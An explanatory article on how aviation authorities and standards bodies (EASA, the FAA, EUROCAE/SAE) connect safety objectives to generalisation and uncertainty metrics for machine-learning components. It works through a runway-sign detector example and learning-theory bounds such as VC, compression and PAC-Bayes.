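# Metrics for generalisation and uncertainty in testing machine-learning components for aviation

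## How aviation sets safety targets and what a trained model changes

Developers and aviation authorities use metrics for generalisation and uncertainty to judge a machine-learning (ML) component before it enters service. Generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers for inputs that were not used in its development. Uncertainty metrics concern the confidence, or margin of error, that some models attach to each answer. An *ML model* is the trained mathematical function, such as a neural network that finds a runway in an image. An *ML component* is the model plus the pre-processing, post-processing, software and hardware around it, which engineers treat as one part of the aircraft or ground system.

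Aviation already has a method for deciding how safe a part must be, and a metric for a trained model is of little use to an authority unless it connects to that method. In a 2026 paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked for a clear link between evidence about AI and the safety assessment. EASA has also published detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for comment.

### From hazard to number

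The method begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail, and grade every failure condition by its worst credible effect. The grade limits how often the condition may occur. For large airliners, the scale is in the US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1B*. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces the assurance levels that the industry guideline ARP4754A pairs with the same grades.

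| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINOR | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| MAJOR | Significantly smaller margins, more crew workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| HAZARDOUS | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
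| CATASTROPHIC | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The limit in the third column is the *quantitative safety objective*, the highest acceptable average probability of the adverse event. The FAA defines this average as the predicted number of times the condition will occur during the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. In a fleet that flies ten million hours, a given MINOR condition may therefore occur about ten thousand times, a given MAJOR one about a hundred times, and a given CATASTROPHIC one with a probability of about one in a hundred.

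The FAA introduced these figures in 1982, when aircraft were acquiring more and more safety-critical systems, and meant them only to supplement engineering judgement. For MINOR conditions, the circular does not require the applicant to prove the number, because it accepts common industry practice as sufficient.

The running example is a camera system that detects runway signs, which *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, adapts from an earlier case study. A camera on the nose side of a taxiing aircraft films the scene ahead. A neural network determines whether each image shows a "No Entry" sign, and post-processing confirms a sign if enough of twelve such results agree. The system then alerts the crew that a restricted area is near. Pilots look out for the signs anyway, so a missing alert removes only an extra layer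 of protection. The failure condition is therefore MINOR, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which computes the probability of a failure condition from the probabilities of its causes, divides this allowance among the parts of the system and leaves the ML component 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation for missed signs.

The grade depends on what the aircraft does with the output. In Durand and colleagues' sample hazard analysis for a vision-based landing system, a failure to detect the runway counts as MAJOR, with a required probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, although the network may be much like the one that detects signs.

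### Why software has no failure probability

Severity also sets the *development assurance level*, the grade of rigour required of the development process. This level addresses mistakes made during development, whereas the safety objective addresses random hardware failures, whose rate engineers can estimate and enter in a fault tree. Code does not wear out, but a mistake in it is present from delivery and gives the same wrong output whenever the conditions that trigger it return.

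For a simple system, exhaustive testing can find such mistakes. For a complex one, the FAA notes, it may be impossible to determine all the states, or to run all the tests even if the states were known. The authorities therefore accept a rigorous development process instead of exhaustive proof. Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and they do more of this work the more severe the failure would be. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, called ED-12C in Europe. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) treats the standard as a *means of compliance*, a method the authority accepts for showing that a product meets a requirement, and lets applicants propose another.

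This process does not produce a failure probability for the software. The guidelines deliberately avoid the notion, as Pai points out, and a conventional fault tree omits software logic errors. When EASA proposed changes to its guidance in 2016, Airbus objected that an assurance level is not a safety objective. EASA accepted the comment in part and explained that, for development errors, an objective such as "Extremely Improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, such as level A. Confidence in level A software therefore rests on the authority's judgement that a process of that rigour leaves few enough errors, not on a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

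Training removes much of what makes the judgement credible. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look in every light and weather, so developers supply images instead of a specification. A reviewer then cannot trace the trained parameters back to any written requirement. A team can follow each step of a sound process and still produce a network that misses some signs.

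### A deterministic model with a failure frequency

A frozen network, one that stops learning before it enters service, is as deterministic as ordinary code. Show it the same image twice and it gives the same answer twice, right or wrong. Randomness comes in from outside, because nobody controls which images the camera will meet. If the set of inputs on which the model errs stays fixed, and the inputs arrive with certain frequencies, then errors also arrive with a certain frequency. Pai turns this into a definition:

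**P(failure) = Σₓ e(x) · P(x)**

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation, and e(x) equals 1 if the model errs on x and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the total probability of the inputs on which the model is wrong. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose the sign detector could receive only four images: a sign in clear daylight (probability 0.80), at dusk (0.15), in rain (0.04) and against a low sun (0.01). It misses the sign in the last two, so its failure probability is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. At another airport, the low-sun image has probability 0.06 and the clear-daylight image 0.75. The failure probability there is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, twice as high even though the model's parameters are the same, because it depends on both the model and its surroundings.

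For a task with two possible answers, Pai proves that this sum equals the *generalisation error* of learning theory, which is the average loss over all inputs when a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. Machine-learning statistics can therefore be used to obtain a number for a fault tree. Pai accordingly includes the sign detector's malfunction in the fault tree as an event with a probability, and acknowledges that this departs from convention.

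The formula applies equally well to ordinary software, since a program with a bug also errs on a fixed set of inputs that turn up with some frequency. The difference lies in what developers expect. They mean to find and correct every error in conventional code, so budgeting for remaining errors would amount to planning for known defects. A trained model normally has some remaining errors, and developers can seldom say in advance which inputs will cause them. Even so, EASA says in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

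The formula also gives a probability per input, while the safety objective applies per flight hour. To convert between them, engineers need to know how many images the system handles and how the post-processing combines them. Pai's method makes this conversion for the twelve-image rule.

### What the data can reveal

Nobody knows P(x) exactly or can check e(x) for every image, so developers must work from samples. To say what those samples should represent, they need an *operational design domain* (ODD), the range of conditions and inputs in which the component is meant to work. For the sign detector, the ODD would include taxi speeds up to 30 knots, signs up to 85 metres away, and the kinds of light and weather. Ranges alone don't give P(x), which the formula needs. EASA's definition also includes the distribution of the operating parameters within their ranges, and Durand and colleagues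 ask for the expected proportions of the conditions. A data set has *representativeness* when its examples are distributed as they would be in operation.

Developers divide the data into three parts. They use *training data* to set the model's parameters, *validation data* to choose what training does not set, such as the number of layers in the network, and *test data* only to measure the finished model. Durand and colleagues would have a separate quality or certification team hide the test data from the developers. A model can fit the peculiarities of its training images and do badly on new ones, and a developer who reads the test results, adjusts the model and tests again has started to fit the test data too. Video can cause a less obvious leak, because neighbouring frames of one taxi run are nearly identical. If some go into training and others into the test, the test measures memory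 as much as generalisation.

*In-sample error* is the error on development data, and *out-of-sample error* is the error on inputs the model first receives in operation. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between them. Sources differ on which data count as in-sample. In learning theory, including the work of Vidot and colleagues, in-sample error is usually the error on the training data, while EASA also counts validation and test data. Suppose the sign detector misses 1% of signs in training, 4% in the test and 5% in service, though nobody knows the last figure. Measured from the training error, the gap is four percentage points, although an estimate based on the test would have been three. Measured from the test error, the gap is one point. A claim that "the gap is below two points" would therefore be true only if the gap is measured from the test error, so anyone making such a claim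 has to state which in-sample error they used.

A small gap does not prove that a model is good, either. A detector that misses 30% of signs both in training and in service has no gap. The safety assessment requires the out-of-sample error, and the gap helps developers estimate it from a figure they can measure.

Errors also differ in whether more data would reduce them. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge. If the training set has no signs half covered in snow, the detector may well fail on them, and adding suitable images would help. EASA also includes in this category the case where the ODD itself omits snow because nobody thought of it. *Aleatory uncertainty* comes from randomness in the data, such as camera sensor noise or annotators' labelling errors. A distant sign that covers only a few noisy pixels stays hard to read even if the developers add many more pictures of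 distant signs.

### Two things to measure

A model may also output an estimate of how far each answer can be trusted, and EASA foresees that an onboard monitor could use these estimates. Their accuracy is a separate question from how often the model is wrong. *Calibration* is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers given with 90% confidence should be correct.

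Three hypothetical detectors process 1,000 images, each containing a sign. Each detector assigns every answer a probability of being right.

| Detector | Signs missed | Stated confidence | Misses that this confidence implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 99.9% on every image | 1 |
| B | 300 | 70% on every image | 300 |
| C | 50 | 99% on 900 images, 59% on the other 100 | 9 + 41 = 50 |

Detector A finds the most signs, but its stated confidence is wrong by a factor of twenty. Detector B is perfectly calibrated but misses almost a third of the signs. A would rank first if the test measured only errors, and measuring only calibration would not distinguish B from C.

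Suppose C's misses match its confidence, with 9 among the 900 confident answers and 41 among the 100 doubtful ones. If the system passes the doubtful images to another safeguard, 9 misses go through without warning, compared with 20 for detector A. The less accurate model could then be the safer component, but only if the other safeguard works and acts in time. That safeguard would also have to handle the 59 of the 100 doubtful images that C had answered correctly. A metric of self-assessment cannot be used to judge safety until someone specifies what the system does with a doubtful answer.

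Engineers and researchers have proposed four main ways to quantify a model's generalisation and uncertainty: bounds from learning theory, which limit the generalisation gap with a stated probability; test samples large enough to check the model against its safety target; calibrated error estimates that the system can check in flight; and prediction sets that contain the true value in a guaranteed share of cases. The proposals differ on whether test data represent operation, whether averages can provide assurance about rare failures, and whether a standard should fix the metric, the threshold or the procedure.

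## What EASA, the FAA and the standards committees now ask for

Neither EASA nor the FAA has yet adopted a binding rule that sets a generalisation or uncertainty metric for ML components. Existing rules on safety objectives and software assurance still apply. For machine learning, the authorities have so far added non-binding guidance, proposals open to comment and agreements with individual applicants.

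EASA makes the most detailed requests in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. EASA states that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". EASA may still apply it to a project by referring to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how one applicant will deal with a point the existing rules leave open. The paper sets out *objectives*, which the applicant should meet, and for many of them it lists "anticipated means of compliance", the methods EASA expects to accept.

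EASA covers only systems that assist a human (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2), and excludes models that keep learning in service. At first it will not accept ML components with parts at development assurance level A or B, because operational experience is limited and some of the hardest objectives still lack a means of compliance. Under the usual pairing of levels with failure conditions, this leaves MINOR and MAJOR failure conditions. The sign detector falls within this range, as does the runway detector under Durand and colleagues' grading.

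### The learning objectives

Objective LM-04 is one sentence long: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." EASA defines such a bound as a statement about probability:

**P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ**

E_in is the model's in-sample error and E_out is its out-of-sample error, meaning its error in operation. The applicant claims that the gap between them is smaller than ε, and δ is the accepted chance that the claim is false. The probability is taken over all data sets of the same size that the developers might have collected. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, more than 95% of those data sets would produce a model whose out-of-sample error is within one percentage point of its in-sample error. The developers have only one data set, and they can't determine from the bound whether it is one of the exceptions.

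EASA gives no values for ε or δ. Under another objective, LM-02, applicants define the acceptable levels of their metrics, and EASA expects these levels to depend on the use case. EASA describes two ways to obtain a bound. One is based on the complexity of the model family, but EASA concedes that for large neural networks this bound is often too loose unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of training data. The other uses test results instead, which requires a large test set in addition to the training data.

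LM-04 is also unclear about what in-sample error means. In the text, EASA describes in-sample errors as those computed during the development phase, which would include test errors, but the key to its formula defines E_in as the training error. For the sign detector, the gap was one point using test error and four points using training error.

LM-07 concerns the choice of model family. Suppose a team trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh data set. In the textbook definition, *bias* is the distance between the models' average answer and the truth, and *variance* is how much the answers differ from one model to the next. Very simple models tend to have high bias, and very flexible ones tend to have high variance. EASA asks applicants to account for this trade-off and to show that they can reproduce the training. It suggests estimating bias and variance with methods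 such as k-fold sampling, in which developers divide the data into k parts and train k times, leaving out a different part each time.

In LM-08 the applicant confirms that the bias and variance of the selected model meet the requirements, but here EASA measures them differently. Bias is the mean of the in-sample error, and variance is the statistical variance of that error. If a network has memorised every training image, its in-sample error is always zero, so both figures are zero. Its variance in the textbook sense could still be very high, since other training images would have produced a quite different network. EASA's measure of bias makes some sense, because low training error is a rough sign that a model is flexible enough for its task. The measure of variance is harder to defend, because it is zero for a model that has memorised its training data, which is the kind of model the textbook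 quantity is meant to detect.

An applicant who follows the other objectives should still catch such a model. Resampling under LM-07 would probably reveal it, and LM-09 requires a measurement on the test set. EASA wants the applicant to pass this result back to the safety assessment and to explain any difference between the metrics used in the test and those used for the bound. If the developers return to the data or the training after a poor result, they may need a new, independent test set.

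Finally, under LM-14, the applicant verifies the anticipated bound with the test data. This works when the bound comes from model complexity. If the applicant computed the bound from the test set, the same images can't provide an independent check, and EASA offers no guidance for that case.

### From a test result to a failure probability

Objective SA-01 connects these measurements to the safety assessment. Where the assessment has to be quantitative, EASA wants performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode, with margins for the generalisation gap. EASA gives a nine-step example. The right-hand column below applies the steps to the sign detector, using invented figures and assuming one sign per taxi operation.

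| Step | What the applicant does | Sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes the inputs and outputs of the model and the conventional processing around it | One image in, "sign" or "no sign" out; post-processing combines twelve results |
| 2 | Lists the failure modes | Missed sign, false alert |
| 3 | Chooses metrics and provisional thresholds | Share of sign images missed, at most 5% |
| 4 | Converts the metric into a failure probability | 4% missed in the test: 0.04 per image |
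| 5 | Quantifies the generalisation bound and sets a margin | Gap from the test error below one point: margin 0.01 |
| 6 | Converts the metric again, with the margin | 0.05 per image |
| 7 | Analyses how post-processing changes the probability | Eight of twelve results must agree, so five misses lose the sign: 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 | Studies where errors are high and develops mitigations | Misses gather in low sun: restrict use or add a safeguard |
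| 9 | Derives the safety requirements | Maximum miss rate, eight-of-twelve rule, low-sun restriction |

The ML component's allowance for missed signs was 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, so this detector just passes. That result depends largely on the margin. The figure in step 7 would be 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ with no margin and 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ with a margin of two points, in which case the detector would fail with the same test result. EASA expects some iteration here. If the bound requires too large a margin, the applicant can constrain the training to obtain a stronger bound, or change the system's architecture so that it tolerates more errors.

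The figures in step 7 also assume that the twelve misses are independent of each other. EASA asks for a check of independence when a designer duplicates a function in separate items and relies on their errors being uncorrelated. Successive images of the same sign would need that check just as much.

EASA also warns that errors of this sort are "quantities on average". The bound in step 5 holds for almost all data sets, but it limits only the average error over all inputs. A detector that misses 5% of sign images overall may miss every sign that stands against a low sun. On a taxi run in those conditions, all twelve images would fail together, and the calculation in step 7 would no longer be valid. Step 8 is meant to find such conditions, but it can do so only if the development data contain them. EASA does not specify how an applicant should adjust the probability to account for what step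 8 finds.

### Which uncertainty gets its own assessment

Under SA-01, the applicant also lists the sources of uncertainty and classifies each as aleatory or epistemic. The applicant should minimise aleatory uncertainty as far as practicable, assess its effects on the whole system and, in a quantitative assessment, allow for it without compromising safety. For epistemic uncertainty, EASA refers the applicant to the learning-assurance objectives, which govern the data and the training, and asks for no separate assessment.

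Aviation treats conventional systems similarly, using a rigorous process to address development mistakes and numbers to assess random hardware failures. On that view, a training set without snow-covered signs is a mistake for the developers to correct. The approach makes some sense, because nobody can calculate the probability of an unforeseen condition.

However, even when more data could reduce an uncertainty, the developers stop collecting at some point, and the model enters service with whatever gaps remain. The margin for the generalisation gap covers only the risk that a limited sample misrepresents the conditions it came from. If the developers drew no images from snowy days, the bound does not apply to snow. Realistic test images already contain camera noise, so the measured error rate largely includes its effect. EASA thus asks for a separate assessment of the kind of uncertainty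 that comes from sources such as camera noise, which an ordinary test captures better than it captures gaps in the data.

Monitoring can partly help. EASA expects the system to detect inputs outside the ODD and to stay safe when they occur, and acknowledges that detection is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings. A monitor that checks only the limits of the ODD would not flag the snow-covered sign if the ODD includes snow but the training set does not. A monitor that used the model's own uncertainty estimates might do better, but none of the objectives SA-01 to SA-03 or LM-01 to LM-15 includes a metric for whether those estimates are calibrated.

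SA-02 and SA-03 extend the assessment into service. The applicant decides which operational data to record, partly to look for distribution shift, and defines in advance the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether the design assumptions still hold. EASA anticipates that applicants will update the original safety analysis with these data. For the sign detector, that would mean replacing the estimated 5% with a rate observed at real airports, which requires a way to find out afterwards which signs the detector missed.

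### What Europe has proposed since

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. The terms of reference for its AI rulemaking task, RMT.0742, take Issue 02 as the basis. The first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 (EASA conference paper, 2026). In it, EASA proposes detailed specifications in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. They cover Level 1 and Level 2 systems and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as technology-independent. Such specifications would normally leave particular metrics to the means of compliance.

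Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that the industry was still waiting for EASA's responses in September. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to each domain of aviation. The specifications are not binding until EASA and the EU complete the process.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA's announcement (2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, in which a human may be remote or absent, as the main additions. It mentions no change to the generalisation or safety-assessment objectives, but it is only a few paragraphs long and unlikely to cover such detail. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to the paper's opening chapters, still places evidence of generalisation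 within learning assurance. According to the guide, the aim is to bound and manage uncertainty, since nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system.

mefby also describes a new credit for "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that a system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. This could affect the metrics indirectly, because EASA scales its demands for evidence to the assurance level. The draft would also let systems run in "shadow operations" to gather real-world data, which could help applicants estimate the out-of-sample error before anyone relies on the system's output.

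In its paper for the September 2026 conference, EASA advises other authorities to ask applicants how they verify that a model has the necessary "generalisation and robustness properties", but it suggests no particular metric. In Issue 02, EASA expected MLEAP, its research project on machine-learning approval, to refine the means of compliance for LM-04. It still describes that work as central to making AI assurance workable.

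### A joint standard still in draft

A finished industry standard could fill some of these gaps, as DO-178C did for software. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The committee presented its seventh draft to an FAA meeting in August 2025. According to the slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue is limited to supervised learning with models that stay fixed in service, and to level C and below. That ceiling matches EASA's for aircraft, but for ground systems the draft extends to software assurance level 2 in air traffic management, which EASA's Issue 02 excludes for the time being. A developer of such a system could therefore follow the standard and still fall outside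 what EASA has said it will initially accept.

The committee is much less specific about metrics than EASA is. In the text of the slides, SAE International and EUROCAE call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", but they give no metric for generalisation or uncertainty. They also treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This is quite different from Pai's approach, in which a model has a failure probability that goes into the fault tree. The two views are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its performance threshold and that everyone accepts the errors below it. That would require deriving the threshold from the quantitative safety objective, and the slides don't show how to do this.

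The schedule for ED-324 has slipped. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to wider comment on 1 August, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. But EUROCAE's annual report of June 2026 (EUROCAE, 2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so the first users of the standard may have to choose their metrics without them.

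The delay matters to EASA, which wants the standard in time to support its rulemaking. The FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of the two authorities by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. For the memorising network, the FAA would care less about a complete record of its training than about evidence of how it performs.

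### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. When an applicant proposes something that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA and the applicant record an agreed solution in an *issue paper*, which applies to that project. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this a bottom-up strategy, in contrast to EASA's preference for writing guidance first.

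The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance takes the same approach. It sets out principles for future requirements but no detailed certification rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants to use existing methods wherever they are adequate and begin with low-criticality functions. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt, and will start with learned systems. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. The FAA looks to industry standards for common methods, so it has an interest in ED-324 despite its reservations.

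In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to turn these into requirements for each system and prove that the deployed system meets them. The table below lists the definitions reported by Bezzecchi and colleagues alongside the closest parts of EASA's Issue 02.

| Characteristic | What it means | Closest part of EASA's Issue 02 |
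|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Performance evaluation, LM-05 and LM-09 |
| Behaviour | The outputs for inputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | LM-10, and SA-01 on inputs outside the ODD |
| Expected error | A statistical measurement of the error when the model makes predictions | Out-of-sample error in LM-04 |
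| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output calculation is | 1 − δ in LM-04, or none |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Stability of the trained model, LM-12 |
| Data completeness | Modelling data cover the domain of valid inputs | Data-management objectives |

The two authorities are thus interested in many of the same properties. The FAA's list does not include a generalisation bound, and an applicant could presumably estimate the expected error directly from a test. "Level of confidence" could mean the confidence an engineer can have in a measured error rate, which a larger test set will raise. It could also mean the confidence attached to each answer, in which case the applicant has to show calibration, and a larger test set will only make the measurement of calibration more accurate. A detector can do well on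 one and badly on the other, so the issue paper for a given project would have to specify which is meant.

### The first applications

Collins Aerospace has taken one ML function, Recommended Cruise Level, through the issue-paper process. The function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The company deliberately chose a function at level D, the same level as the sign detector. It gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its ODD, and the training data and process, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. They then agreed on a means of compliance, and Bezzecchi and colleagues present this agreement as proof that the existing process can handle machine learning. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own assessment.

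The agreement settles how Collins may show compliance but does not in itself approve a product. The function also avoids one of the main difficulties of the sign detector, because its network imitates an existing algorithm, which developers can run to get the right answer for as many inputs as they like. In its concept paper, EASA makes an exception for such "surrogate models" and would allow a test set made up entirely of data from a high-fidelity model. No algorithm can supply the correct answers for camera images in the same way, which limits what developers can learn from the Collins case about vision systems.

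EASA has already used special conditions and Certification Review Items, based on its concept paper, for applications from several manufacturers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, and CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions an AI-based traffic detection system that might be certified early in 2026. Both are forecasts, and neither shows that an approval followed or what generalisation evidence EASA would have accepted. In mid-2026, Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported that EASA and the FAA were still developing their guidance.

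## The case for bounds from learning theory

Objective LM-04 calls for a bound on the generalisation gap. Using learning theory, developers can compute one without a test set from the number of training examples, a measure of how flexible the model family is, and the risk δ they accept that the bound does not hold.

Such a bound has several advantages for an aviation authority. Developers can calculate it before they collect any images, and so plan the size of the data set. The result comes with a confidence level, which a bare accuracy figure lacks. The bound also holds for every model in the family at once, so a team can train fifty sign detectors, keep the one that does best on the training images, and still rely on the same bound. By contrast, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and the Swiss company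 Daedalean, warn that uncontrolled comparisons of several models on a test set may invalidate the guarantee it gives.

If two model families fit the training data equally well, the simpler one has the smaller bound, so an applicant who chose the larger network would need a larger margin in the safety assessment. The bounds hold for any shape of P(x), the distribution of inputs in operation, provided that the training examples are independent draws from it. Whether anyone can collect such data is disputed.

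### Why the gap shrinks with data and grows with capacity

Suppose a developer fixes one sign detector in advance and then runs it on N independent images. Its error rate on them is an average of N zeros and ones, and such averages settle near the true value as N grows. Hoeffding's inequality gives the speed:

**P(|E_out − E_in| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²)**

Training breaks the condition that the model was fixed in advance. The developer searches through many candidates and keeps one that fits, and some candidates will fit the sample by luck. If the family has M members, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading error rate is at most M times the bound for a single model. Setting this total equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula in *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), a set of university lecture notes:

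**ε = √[(log M + log(2/δ)) / 2N]**

All logarithms here are natural. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the gap for a single fixed model is below 1.4 percentage points. If the developer chooses from a thousand models, the bound rises to 2.3 points, and with a million models it rises to 3.0. The bound grows slowly because the number of models, M, enters only through its logarithm.

Most families have infinitely many members because their parameters vary continuously, so the proof uses the number of different sets of answers instead of the number of parameter settings. For example, a crude detector might report a sign whenever an image's brightness exceeds a threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but on N images of different brightness they produce only N + 1 different sets of answers, because the answers change only when the threshold passes the brightness of one of the images.

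The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, d, is the largest number of inputs on which a family can produce every possible set of yes-or-no answers. For the brightness detector, d = 1. It can give either answer on one image, but given two, it can never accept the darker and reject the brighter. For straight lines that divide points in a plane, d = 3. They can split three points in all eight ways if the points don't lie on one line, but they can't split any set of four points in all sixteen ways.

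The number of possible answer sets can double with every new input up to d inputs. Beyond d it grows only as a power of N, and Sauer's lemma shows that it is at most (eN/d)^d. The proof replaces the unknown error in operation with the error on a second, imaginary sample of N images, so that only 2N inputs matter. The number of answer sets on those inputs replaces M, and its logarithm is roughly d·log(2N/d). Hoeffding's probability shrinks exponentially with N, while the number of answer sets grows much more slowly, so the gap must close with enough data. A larger d requires more data.

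EASA prints the result in this form in its concept paper:

**gap < √[(d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]**

### What the formula gives for a network with a million parameters

For common types of network, d is at least on the order of the number of parameters, so 10⁶ is a modest value for a network that processes camera images. The table uses EASA's formula with δ = 0.05.

| VC dimension d | Gap with 10⁶ examples | Gap with 10⁸ examples | Examples needed for a gap of 0.01 |
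|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |

A camera that takes 30 images per second would need about 130 years to collect 1.2 × 10¹¹ images, and neighbouring frames would not be independent. EASA's formula is also somewhat optimistic, because it leaves out constants that appear in full proofs. One common textbook version gives a gap bound of 3.7 instead of 0.83. Theorists call a bound of 3.7 *vacuous*, because an error rate can't exceed 1 and the bound therefore contains no information.

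Even the bound in the middle row is too loose for the safety assessment. Suppose the sign detector has d = 10,000 and misses 1% of a million training images of signs. The bound adds 23 percentage points, so the guaranteed maximum miss rate is 24% per image. At that rate, under the eight-of-twelve rule and treating the images as independent, the system would lose the sign in about 14% of taxi operations, nearly 700 times its allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴. To lower the guaranteed maximum to 5% per image, where the detector just passes, the team would need about 59 million independent images of signs.

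Real networks do far better than this. AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, learned to classify new photographs from only 1.2 million labelled ones. The VC bound is so loose because it has to hold for every classifier in the family and for every distribution, and some of those classifiers generalise very badly. For example, ordinary image networks can memorise randomly labelled images, making no training errors but doing no better than guessing on new images.

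The lecture notes then cover *Rademacher complexity*, which depends on the actual data and so can be smaller than a measure based on d. It measures how closely, on average, the best-fitting member of the family can match random labels of +1 or −1 assigned to the training examples. But a family that can memorise any labelling matches them perfectly, so the bound is again vacuous. A useful bound for such a family must depend on the particular model that training produced.

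### Compression and PAC-Bayes

A *compression bound* does this with the formula for M models. If the developers can write the trained network in k bits, using a code they fixed in advance, at most 2ᵏ models have a description of that length, so log M is at most k·log 2. A network with a million 32-bit parameters takes 32 million bits, so a gap of 0.01 would require about 1.1 × 10¹¹ examples, much the same as under the VC bound. If the developers can delete and round parameters until the network fits into 10,000 bits, a million examples are enough to keep the gap below 0.059.

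The guarantee applies only to the compressed network, so developers must either install that network on the aircraft or show separately that the original behaves the same way. This may matter less in aviation than elsewhere, because teams often have to shrink a network for onboard hardware, and EASA already requires them to assess the effect of such changes.

The bound is tighter for a compressed network that makes no training errors. It becomes (log M + log(1/δ))/N, without the square root, which reduces the 5.9 points to 0.7. Zero training error would be suspicious for a network that processes camera images, because some labels are probably wrong. It is a more reasonable aim for a network that imitates an existing algorithm, such as Collins Aerospace's cruise-level function, and such bounds may well be used there first.

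*PAC-Bayes* bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", measure how far training has moved the network. Before seeing the data, the developers choose a probability distribution P over the parameters, called the prior. After training they choose a second distribution Q, usually a cloud of small random variations around the trained values. One standard version of the bound is:

**E_out(Q) ≤ E_in(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N]**

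KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as Q narrows or moves away from P. If the network works equally well over a wide range of parameter values, Q can be broad, the divergence stays small and the number of parameters hardly matters. The errors in the formula are averages over Q, so the guarantee strictly applies only to a network that draws new parameters from Q for each image. A certified component would normally have fixed parameters, so its developers would need a further argument to extend the guarantee to it.

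Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, showed that a PAC-Bayes bound can be useful for a real network. They trained a network with about 471,000 parameters to sort handwritten digits into two groups, using 55,000 images. Its VC dimension was in the tens of millions, so a VC bound was useless. The PAC-Bayes bound limited the error to about 16%, and the error on test images was about 3%. When they trained a network on random labels, which give it nothing to generalise from, the bound correctly rose above 1.

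The bound depends heavily on the prior. Centring the prior on the network's random starting values tightens the bound significantly. Treating the parameters as independent in Q simplifies the computation but limits how tight the bound can get.

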